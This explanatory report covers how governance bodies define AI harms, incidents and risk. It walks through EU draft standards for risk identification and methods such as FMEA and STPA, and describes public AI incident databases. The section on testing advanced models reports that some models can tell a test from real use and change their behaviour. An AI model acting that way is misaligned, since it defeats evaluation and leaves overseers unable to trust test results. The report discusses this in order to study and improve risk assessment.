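# Identifying AI harms, assessing overall AI risk and setting common standards: what governance bodies discuss across borders

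## Harm, hazard, incident and risk, and the bodies that discuss them

AI risk governance means identifying the harms that AI systems cause or could cause, judging how serious they are, and deciding what the people who build, sell and use those systems must do about them. National governments and the European Union write the binding rules. Several international bodies, which cannot write such rules, try to get governments to describe AI harms and risks in the same terms. Common terms are needed because AI products easily cross borders into places with different laws.

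The same program for reading job applications, scoring them and passing the best ones to a recruiter can face different legal requirements in different countries. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that employment is one of eight areas in which the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, can classify a system as "high-risk" because of its purpose. The rules for those areas apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The company behind the program will then need a risk-management system, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and an entry in an EU database, among other duties listed in a legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so the program would be subject there to ordinary employment law and any AI law the state has passed. A third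 country might require only registration.

Such differences cost money. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* argues that conflicting rules burden start-ups most, because they can't afford a compliance department for each market, and that they give other firms a reason to operate from permissive countries and reach the strict ones through intermediaries. The differences also make it harder for regulators to learn from one another. If a regulator in Seoul finds that the program marks down older applicants, a regulator in Dublin can use that finding only if the two offices mean roughly the same thing by "harm", "incident" and "AI system". They may not, because even the definition of AI varies between jurisdictions, as the law firm White & Case points out. The remedy is usually called interoperability, which means that different national rules work together well enough for regulators in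 one country to use evidence produced under the rules of another.

### From hazard to harm

The clearest vocabulary comes from product safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two worldwide federations of national standards bodies, publish *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, for people who write safety standards. Its main terms build on one another, as the example of a kettle shows.

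The guide defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A kettle full of boiling water is a hazard, even in an empty house. When a small child plays beneath the counter with the cord in reach, there is a hazardous situation, meaning that a person (or property, or the environment) is exposed to the hazard. If the child pulls the cord and the kettle tips, that is a hazardous event, one that can cause harm, in this case a scald.

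The guide defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", and it breaks the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family boils the kettle 1,000 times a year, the child is in reach one time in ten, she pulls the cord on one in 500 of those occasions, and an adult catches the kettle half the time. Multiplying 1,000 by 1/10, 1/500 and 1/2 gives 0.1 scalds a year, or about one every ten years. Risk also depends on how severe a scald is, and the guide gives no formula for combining severity with probability, so people can agree on both and still disagree about how this risk ranks against, say, a bruise every week.

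The sum also shows why a list of hazards is little help in judging risk. A shorter cord makes the accident much less likely, though the water is just as hot. If the kettle instead stops heating at 50 degrees, the accident is just as likely but the injury is milder. In a house that children never visit, the original kettle is the same hazard but poses a far smaller risk.

Guide 51 also defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on "the current values of society". Two countries could therefore accept every definition above and every number in the kettle calculation, and one of them could still ban long cords. A shared vocabulary doesn't remove that kind of disagreement, but it lets both sides see that they disagree about values rather than about the size of the risk.

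"Incident" is missing from the guide's list of terms. For AI, the most widely discussed definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. An AI incident, as the OECD explainer *Name it to tame it* sets it out, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be

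- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

If kettles had the same rule, the scald would be an incident. A kettle that fell and missed the child would not be.

The OECD calls a potentially harmful event, or near miss, an "AI hazard". Product safety uses "hazard" differently, to mean a source of harm, such as boiling water. The OECD's meaning is closer to an event, such as a fall. From here on, "hazard" alone means a source of harm, and "OECD AI hazard" means an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

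The IEC's electrotechnical vocabulary (2013) notes that French uses "risque" for both hazard and risk. An electric shock hazard is a "risque de choc électrique", and the probability of harm combined with its severity is also "risque". English and French delegates can therefore translate each other correctly and still misunderstand. Definitions of hazard vary too. A multilingual glossary hosted by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, includes a Council of Europe definition of hazard as a dangerous event or circumstance, and one from the EU's research centre that defines it as a lack of predictability. The meaning of "risk" is also disputed, since some standards written for managers define it without mentioning harm.

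In the job application example, suppose the program has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down people with career gaps. That tendency is the hazard. The hazardous situation begins when an employer runs real applications through the program. If a qualified woman who took three years off to raise children loses an interview because of her score, and this breaches discrimination law, it is an AI incident under the OECD's definition. Guide 51 would not count it as harm, because its definition covers only injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. This difference is easy to overlook because both documents use the word "harm", yet much of what worries people about AI falls under the OECD's definition but not Guide 51's. Below, "harm" has the wider sense of injury or damage to people, their rights, property, society or the environment.

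### Three jobs that share a vocabulary

"Assessing AI risk" can mean at least three different tasks, and much confusion comes from expecting one to produce the results of another.

Testers identify harms by probing an AI system before release, and other people collect reports of what went wrong afterwards. They produce test results, incident records and harm catalogues, which organise and define kinds of harm or risk. Developers use these to decide what to fix in a particular system, auditors to decide what to check, and regulators to decide whom to investigate.

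A health minister who wants to know whether scalds deserve more money than falls or house fires, and whether the problem is growing, won't find the answer in that log, though she will certainly want to read it. She needs somebody to weigh the log against other evidence. The same goes for AI. A broad risk assessment draws on many kinds of evidence to judge how serious the risks of AI are overall, how they affect one another and where they are heading. It usually takes the form of an expert report, and its readers are governments and legislators with priorities to set. (Guide 51 uses "risk assessment" for something much narrower: identifying the hazards of one product, estimating the risk and deciding whether it is tolerable. Someone who has done this for a CV-sorting program has not assessed the risk of AI.)

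Agreeing on terms produces definitions, reporting forms, tables that match one country's requirements with another's, and standards. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out definitions, requirements or methods. Companies use these materials to show that they have done what a customer or regulator expects, and regulators use them to compare cases. Agreeing on terms does not uncover new facts about the world, but identifying harms and assessing overall risk both depend on it. If one hospital logs a scald only when the patient stays overnight and another logs every visit, their combined total is meaningless. Matching the logs would make the figures comparable but would not in itself prevent burns.

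### Who does what, and who can bind anyone

Seven bodies come up repeatedly in these discussions. None can pass a law or fine a company, but they differ in how directly their statements reach the lawmakers and regulators who can.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to every UN member state and to companies, researchers and civil society. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it and restricted it to non-military AI. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) contrasts it with the G7, the G20 and the OECD, which are more exclusive. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets next in New York in May 2027. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes it as "not a negotiating forum". Each session ends with a summary that the two co-chairs write on their own responsibility,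 and no country has to agree to anything. The UN presents this as a strength because countries can take part on an equal footing without the constraints of a negotiation. The co-chairs of the 2027 session will also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas, but these will only feed into a later UN review.

The same resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any one country or institution. They publish a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the Dialogue as the political track and the Panel as its scientific backbone. The Panel's job, of the three, is to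 judge overall risk. But its report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which seems to leave governments the last step in Guide 51's sequence, deciding what is tolerable.

The OECD defines terms such as "AI incident" and helps identify harms through a public monitor that gathers AI incidents from publicly available sources. Its definitions are not binding, and *Name it to tame it* stresses that they leave each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents to cover. Legislators can still draw on them. The AI Act's definition of an AI system builds on the OECD's, although White & Case note that the two are not identical.

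Two other bodies work mainly on methods. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency, and its AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. According to OIML's *International Standards on AI*, an overview by the international organisation for legal metrology, the framework defines the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and NIST has since added a profile for generative AI. The second body is a network of government institutes that test advanced AI. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia,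 Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2026 they completed their first joint guidance, which is voluntary. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice to outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping results comparable.

China is not in that network, but it takes part in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international standards committee on AI. A Chinese expert was leading one of its working groups in late 2024, according to its parent committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42 writes the worldwide technical standards on AI, including the one that defines basic AI concepts and terms. Countries take part through their national standards bodies and have one vote each, according to a presentation by the committee's chair, Diab. The OECD, UNESCO,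 the World Trade Organization and the European Commission have access to SC 42's documents as liaison organisations, so a definition can pass from one forum to another fairly easily. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract relies on them.

In Europe, the AI Act gives some technical standards legal weight. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the act at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished harmonised standard against the act and, if it passes, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard then enjoys a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities start from the assumption that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards are not strictly binding, because a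 company may prove compliance some other way, but few companies will want to argue their case from scratch.

So far only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the process. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that it gives the presumption of conformity only for Article 17 of the act. According to the European Parliament, the rest were still in development in October 2026. The company with the CV-sorting program can therefore rely on a harmonised standard for its quality management, but not yet for its risk-management system or human oversight.

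## Finding harms before an AI system is released

Before release there are no victims to ask, so a company has to work out for itself how its system might harm people. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a procedure for this, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228). The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and its wording may still change. DIN, the German standards body, closed its own public enquiry on 11 November, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026), and publication is planned for 30 March 2027.

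The draft supports Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The duty covers "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", according to *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, a set of European Commission slides (Evas, 2024). The draft's procedure is partly a way to settle which risks a provider could reasonably have foreseen.

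### The draft's four steps, with a welfare example

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a city a system that screens welfare claims for fraud. The city receives 40,000 claims a year, of which 400 are fraudulent. The system gives each claim a score from 0 to 100 and passes the 800 highest-scoring claims to investigators. Of these, 240 are fraudulent and 560 are honest.

The draft's section on risk identification starts with the intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material all define that use. Suppose a provider writes in its manual that the system is only for ranking housing-benefit claims, so that a trained investigator can decide which to check, and that a score is no reason to stop a payment. If the provider also promises in its brochure to stop fraud before the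 money goes out, the intended purpose is wider than the manual suggests, and the analysis has to cover stopped payments too. A team that skips this step doesn't know whose claims to test. It might test claims for all benefits together, get decent results, and never notice that housing claimants move home more often than other claimants.

The next category is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the draft defines as use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It may be unintentional. For example, an investigator with sixty files on her desk might start to treat a score of 95 as proof. This is automation bias, which Evas lists among the risks that providers must cover. Or the city's IT department might connect the scores to the payment system without anyone telling the company, and the system then suspends every claim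 that scores above 90.

Leaving out misuse does the most damage in this example. If investigators only visit the people flagged, 560 mistaken flags mean 560 unnecessary visits, but if a high score stops payments, the same mistakes can leave hundreds of honest households unable to pay the rent. A test of the model alone would not reveal this difference, because the model and its error rate are the same in both cases.

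The team then looks for features of the system that affect risk. This model was trained on old investigations, and a case was labelled as fraud if an investigator found an overpayment. Investigators find overpayments only in the cases they examine, and for years they focused on people whose income changes from month to month. The model also retrains every quarter on the results of the investigations it prompted. The act requires providers to address such feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

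Suppose people with irregular incomes make up a tenth of claimants, commit fraud no more often than anyone else, and receive half of the mistaken fraud flags. The system then wrongly flags about 7% of honest claimants in that group and 0.8% of other honest claimants. A team that never asked what data the model was trained on would have little reason to calculate separate rates for these groups, so it would report only the overall rate of 1.4%, which seems acceptable.

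The team writes down hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations only at this stage. The hazard is the model's tendency to treat irregular income as suspicious. The draft places the risk scenario, which can be written as a story, between the hazard and the hazardous situation. In this one, a warehouse worker on variable shifts reports her pay correctly every month. Her pay doubles from February to March, her claim scores 93, and the payment system holds her April money. The letter requesting payslips goes to an address she left in January. The hazardous situation is that the city runs her claim through a system that can stop her income before anyone has looked at the claim. The harm is that she can't pay the rent, her landlord starts eviction proceedings and her health suffers.

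Under the draft's definition, harm may begin earlier than that, because the definition covers injury to health and any interference with fundamental rights, even one that causes no material loss. If an investigator reads the worker's bank statements without a lawful reason, the worker is harmed even if her money arrives on time and she never finds out.

A team that stopped after the third step would know about the bad labels and the retraining, and would probably try to fix the model. It would miss that the letter went to the wrong address, which changing the model would not fix.

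*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues for building the analysis around such scenarios because sorting systems by intended use is too rigid when circumstances change. It distinguishes the hazard, exposure to it, the vulnerability of the people exposed, and the response. Two claimants given the same wrong score can fare very differently if only one has savings, or if one's city settles appeals in two days and the other's takes ten weeks. The draft also addresses vulnerability, and its definition of a vulnerable group includes people whose circumstances make them dependent on a system's decisions for their livelihood, as many welfare claimants are.

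The later stages work from this list, so a hazard missing from it can go unnoticed through all of them. VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrotechnical association, describes how the provider assesses each identified risk, runs tests, and reduces risks first through design, then protective measures, and only then instructions and training. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider may not sell the system.

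### Starting from parts, from control and from people

The four steps set out what a team should record, but following them won't make anyone think of the old address. Several other methods help with that, and they tend to uncover different harms.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of components. For each one, the analyst asks how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have and what could prevent it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) classes FMEA as a forward method because the analyst works from a component's failure to its consequences, rather than back from a disaster. In the welfare system, one component matches claimants with tax records. If a tax number is missing, it might merge the records of two people with the same name, making an honest claimant seem to be hiding a salary.

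The output is a table. Teams often rank its rows by a priority number, which they get by multiplying scores for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, commonly from 1 to 10 each. If the mistaken match scores 8, 3 and 7, its priority number is 168. This method is crude because a rare catastrophe that scores 10, 1 and 4 gets the same priority number, 40, as a nuisance that scores 2, 5 and 4.

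*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI by adding failures in data, models, tools, organisations and governance, along with the signals that would reveal each one. An FMEA table can then include a row for "unclear escalation paths" as well as one for drifting data. The method is still awkward to apply to the warehouse worker's case, because almost nothing in it broke. The model predicted what it was trained to predict, the payment system ran as configured, and the letter went to the address on file.

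System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better suited to such cases because it treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst starts by listing the losses that the people concerned refuse to accept, which can include a loss of fairness, and drawing a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, such as acting at the wrong time or failing to act when needed, and works out how each could happen. *E-LENS* (2025) describes a hazard in STPA as a state in which no loss has occurred yet but one could follow. That is closer to what prEN 18228 calls a hazardous situation, so two teams comparing their lists of "hazards" may be using the word differently.

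For the welfare system, one control action is "suspend payment". Suspending an honest claimant's payment is unsafe, and so is failing to restart it once she has sent her payslips. When the analyst asks how the second could happen, she finds that the appeals office records its decisions in a separate database that neither the payment system nor the model reads. An analyst using FMEA might miss this problem, since the appeals database itself works correctly. The analyst then turns the findings into constraints, for example that the city must restart payment within two days of a successful appeal.

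There is little evidence on which method finds more harms. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) compares several methods for centres that operate ships from shore. Its experts judged whether each method could address hazards from data communication, the interface between people and machines, human behaviour, and systems that work as designed but are inadequately designed. They judged that STPA could address all four, at least with extensions, and that FMEA could not address the last. This fits the welfare example, but the judgement was preliminary. The experts did not rate how well each method covers a category, and the comparison did not measure how many real hazards each would find.

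An impact assessment starts from the people a system affects. ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard on the subject, gives guidance on what an assessment should contain. According to *Impact Matters!* (2026), the topics include the system's purpose, intended and unintended uses, and possible misuse; technical information about the system, its data and its algorithm; and the effects on the parties concerned. The written assessment would mention the claimant's children and perhaps her landlord, whom a list of the system's components would leave out.

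The quality of such an account depends on the effort people put into it. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that had its own templates for responsible AI. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One team filled in the templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. The researchers observed only one organisation and relied on notes because they could not record, but the findings seem plausible because people often put little effort into mandatory forms.

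Workshops bring in people who know the conditions in which the system will be used. The organisers describe the system in plain terms, and participants raise concerns, offer corrections and sometimes map how it fits into other services. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that this can reveal harmful effects before development starts and expose assumptions the developers didn't know they were making. For example, a welfare adviser would probably soon point out that some letters are never delivered.

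In practice, the people who take part are often representatives. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers mapped a municipal system called Avola with city staff, ombudsmen and civil society organisations, after sessions introducing them to the system and the city's register of algorithms. The researchers chose the ombudsmen and organisations for their role in protecting citizens from administrative harm. The draft European standard calls such representatives "proxies" and defines consultation as seeking views before a decision. Its note on consultation mentions setting criteria for acceptable risk and evaluating risks. In the welfare example, consultation would be at least as useful earlier, while the team is still looking for hazards.

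*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) gives the exercise more structure. It takes five kinds of bias that can enter during development or use, such as data that underrepresent a group or a label that measures the wrong thing, and turns each into a short story set in a particular field. Human participants and a language model then judge which harms could follow for which people, and their answers go into a grid that matches biases with the people concerned. In tests on disease diagnosis and hiring, the links between biases and harms varied with the context, so a list of harms made for one field cannot be assumed to apply in another. The grid records what people find plausible, but the study did not check whether those harms occur.

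Adversarial testing, often called red teaming, needs a working system. Testers deliberately try to make the system fail and record the inputs that made it fail. For the welfare system, they could submit pairs of made-up claims that differ in only one detail, such as a recent change of address, and compare the scores. This gives firmer evidence than imagining possible harms, but only about the part being tested. Comparing scores would not show, for example, what the city does with a score of 93.

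Testing the most advanced models poses a further problem. The International AI Safety Report (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026).

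### Language models as a source of ideas

Developers can also ask a language model what might go wrong. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that do this. AHA! generates examples of harm for each group of people involved. ExploreGen proposes uses for a technology and sorts them by the AI Act's risk categories. BLIP extracts undesirable consequences from online articles. Farsight shows developers reports of incidents involving applications similar to the one they are building. *RiskLens* itself ranks past incidents by how closely their technical, operational and user-facing features match a new product.

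The best test of such suggestions comes from Nahar and colleagues. They recruited practitioners and tried to avoid responsible AI enthusiasts, who are the most likely to volunteer for such a study. The 29 participants with usable data each looked for harms in their own project, using two fairness goals from a Microsoft template. They did one task without help and the other with two stories, written by a language model, about harms their system might cause. Some participants got plain stories generated from a single prompt, while others got "sticky" stories from a longer process designed to make them concrete, severe and surprising.

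In one sticky story, a maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to an office building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it. The study reported that people who read sticky stories spent ten times more time looking for harms than people who read plain ones, and identified five times as many new categories of harm.

Those are big differences for a small change in what people read, and they suggest that a bland list of possible harms does little for people who don't already care. But 29 people is a small sample, and the study measured time, the number and variety of harms, and the depth of reflection. It did not establish whether the extra harms were likely. In a separate check of 240 stories, the more dramatic "sticky" ones were relevant to the system in question less often than the plain ones (89% against 98%).

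Handing the whole analysis to a language model is riskier. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports a test in which models from five vendors carried out standard STPA on three hardware systems. Average thoroughness differed more than threefold between vendors. If one company sends a regulator a longer list of hazards than another, the difference might therefore reflect which models they used rather than how safe their products are. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, found that language models speed up the writing of an FMEA and suggest new failures, but give inconsistent scores for severity, occurrence and detection, so a person has to check them.

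### What companies say they do

The widest international source on company practice is a voluntary scheme that the OECD runs at the G7's request. Organisations report how they apply the Hiroshima code of conduct, a G7 code for developers of advanced AI. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026), a November analysis on the OECD's AI site, covers 31 reports submitted between June and September under version 2.0 of the reporting form. The first version drew 25 published reports in 2025.

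Risk identification and evaluation is the first of the form's seven themes. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count the organisations that claim a practice and read how they describe it. The OECD also simplified the form to attract smaller companies and updated it to account for AI agents.

*Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier OECD article, reports that organisations in the first round described technical assessments, adversarial testing, expert review and engagement with the people concerned. A growing number were also using AI tools to test other AI systems. Larger companies tended to look for society-wide problems such as bias or large-scale misuse, while smaller ones concentrated on risks in their own sector. OECD (2025), which announced the full analysis, described the larger technology firms' practices as generally more advanced, particularly for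 society-wide risks.

In these reports, organisations that chose to take part describe their own practices. A tick next to "adversarial testing" could mean six months' work by outside specialists or an afternoon's work by inexperienced staff, and the free text helps only as far as the company is candid. The reports are good evidence of which methods companies think they should use, but much weaker evidence of how many harms those methods find.

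### Limits, and what can be done about them

The procedure in prEN 18228 begins with an intended purpose, but a general-purpose model doesn't have a single one. The same model might draft wedding speeches and assess welfare claims. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) defines foundation models as pre-trained generative models not developed for an explicit application.

One approach is to do the analysis once a general model is put to a specific use. A company that builds a welfare screener on top of such a model can go through all four steps for the screener. But it will know little about how the model was trained, so it needs information from the developer. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) is partly meant to give such companies guidance on the risks. Another approach is to start from losses instead of uses. *Exploring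 Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the possibility that a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards. The resulting constraint is that the system must detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model, regardless of how the model is being used. A later section covers the EU's separate code for general-purpose models.

Starting from losses seems promising for finding dangers that come from a model's abilities. It helps much less in the case of the warehouse worker, whose trouble came from housing benefit, a threshold and the post, so somebody still has to analyse the particular use.

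Another objection is that the harms people imagine depend on who is imagining them. Experts can be biased and may consider too narrow a range of harms, as Tantalaki and colleagues point out, whereas laypeople may notice everyday consequences that experts overlook. Inviting more people is the obvious response, but it does not guarantee that their concerns will influence the design.

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the county's hotline. The county described community engagement as a priority throughout, and the process also included an external ethical review and two evaluations. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) compares the official documents with what researchers learned from affected families in a study published in 2019. The documents never mention the families' concerns as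 design input that officials received, considered or rejected.

Someone may have raised the concerns in a meeting without recording them, and the 2019 study came out after the launch. But the families could have been asked in 2016. A sensible response would be to log every concern and the reason for acting on it or not, so that an outsider can later see how it was handled. Wider participation also has limits. Claimants know how long an appeal takes, but few could have guessed that the model's label for fraud was wrong. The engineers could have, which is a reason to have both groups look at the same scenarios.

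The hardest objection is that no method can show that its list is complete. In one STPA analysis in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a language model linked each of the 156 unsafe control actions to at least one hazard and derived a constraint from each. This can make the analysis look complete, but the procedure creates those links by design. They show that the analysis followed up every unsafe control action it listed, but they can't reveal a controller or a loss that it left out.

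Article 9 covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks, so a provider doesn't legally have to think of everything. Testers can also estimate how often unknown failures will turn up without listing them. Suppose a tester examines 1,000 sessions with an AI system and finds 40 kinds of failure that each occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimator, a classic statistical method, puts the chance that the next session will bring a new kind of failure at about 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The reasoning is that if many kinds of failure have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up yet.

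Testers tend to check the estimated chance of a new kind of failure as they go and stop when it looks low enough, which invalidates the usual guarantees. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound on that chance that remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop. The researchers tested the bound on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified the failures and they had grouped them into 538 kinds. In repeated simulations, testers needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Even after that much testing, almost one session in ten could still reveal a new kind of failure.

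The guarantee also depends on conditions that a welfare office might struggle to meet. The test cases must resemble future use, or differ from it in a known way, and testers need a workable rule for what counts as a new kind of failure. The calculation does not account for severity, so a misspelt file name and a deleted database each count as one failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected damage if an extremely rare event can do unlimited harm.

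The method also works only if the failure is visible in the record of what the system did. The warehouse worker's record would contain a score of 93 and a suspended payment, both in line with the settings, but the eviction would be in a separate court file. The AI Act therefore requires providers to keep collecting information after release and use it to revise their risk analysis.

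## Finding harms from incidents in use

Much of what a provider learns after release stays inside the company. Outsiders studying how AI systems harm people rely mostly on public incident databases, whose entries come mostly from journalism. The warehouse worker whose benefit stopped after a score of 93 would appear in one only if someone had written about her.

### From an event to a record

Readers can submit news articles to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit project that began in 2020. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how its editors handle these submissions. An editor saves the article as a "report", with its title, author, date and full text, and then decides whether it documents an "incident", which is the database's own short account of a particular event. An incident requires that something specific happened,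 that the article identifies an AI system, that the system helped to cause harm or a near miss, and that at least one source supports the essential facts.

The worker's case could easily fail at the second step. If the article attributes the harm to a "computer error" and never mentions a model, the editor has no AI system to name. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The worker's case passes this test, even though the old address made things worse, because nobody would have held the payment without the score. If a company's AI project exposes staff records through ordinary weak access controls, the case fails because the AI did not cause the leak.

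A near miss counts as an incident in the AIID if something outside the system prevented the harm. An example is a bank clerk stopping a customer from sending money to a fraudster who has cloned the voice of the customer's son. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't count. The OECD would normally label the bank case an AI hazard, since no harm occurred, so the same event can correctly appear under different labels in the two databases.

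If a national paper then picks up the worker's story, an ombudsman investigates, and she sues the city, these developments go into the existing record as further reports because the underlying event is the same. The editor writes a description of about 500 characters, using "reportedly" or "allegedly" for unproven claims, and tags the developer, the organisation using the system, the people harmed and the system itself. The editors do not judge whether the allegations are true. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the record.

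Incidents are harder to count when the same system harms hundreds of people. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and each family could have had its own record. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the whole scandal, so a simple count of incidents gives it the same weight as one lawyer's filing with invented citations.

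### Three databases and their rules

Language models, rather than human editors, choose the individual entries in the OECD's monitor. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a commercial news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, OECD AI hazards or unrelated events. The models then do the same for each article, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a potential harm.

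Another model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It uses three articles, chosen by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries. To merge duplicates, the software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and a model determines whether any of them belongs with it. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. The worker's lawsuit, filed months after her payment stopped, could easily be recorded as a second incident.

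The models can also apply the definition of harm broadly. In one recent record, the OECD monitor classed exam cheating with AI smart glasses as an incident, on the grounds that it made the exams less fair and so harmed communities and institutions. That classification is defensible, but a human editor might have decided otherwise.

The third database is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. People review its entries by hand, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). The repository's definition of an incident requires a sudden event that becomes public, which would exclude harms that build up over years or that confidential settlements keep out of the news.

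| Database | Source of reports | What qualifies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submissions from the public and experts, mostly of press articles | An alleged harm or near miss in which an AI system played a part | Human editors |
| OECD monitor | An automatic news feed | An event that led to harm, or plausibly could | Language models |
| AIAAIC | Manual submissions of public reports | A sudden public event involving disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Human reviewers |

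The AIID held more than 750 incidents in 2024, and its data now feed an MIT tracker that covers 1,600. The OECD's monitor grows faster. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, a trade press article, reported that it added about 330 entries a month in 2025. The OECD's methodology page gives the daily average as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The article's figure is consistent with the lower one.

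A larger database does not necessarily contain more cases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD's monitor and the AIID for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries in the OECD's monitor and 12 in the AIID. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, three individual cases remained from the OECD's monitor and six from the AIID.

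### Rating severity with a language model

Reading 1,600 records closely takes a lot of time, and researchers have to repeat it whenever they want to use different categories. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, presented in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, uses a language model instead. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), by the tracker's developer, explains the method. The tool calls the model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model reads the raw reports, summarises the incident, lists the harms and classifies the incident by categories of risk and cause. (The next section explains how people build such categories.) In the second call, the model receives only the structured facts about the harms and rates their severity.

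The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes separate ratings for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, differential treatment and privacy infringement, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A 4 for financial loss is not meant to be as bad as a 4 for physical harm, so adding the ten scores would not give a meaningful total.

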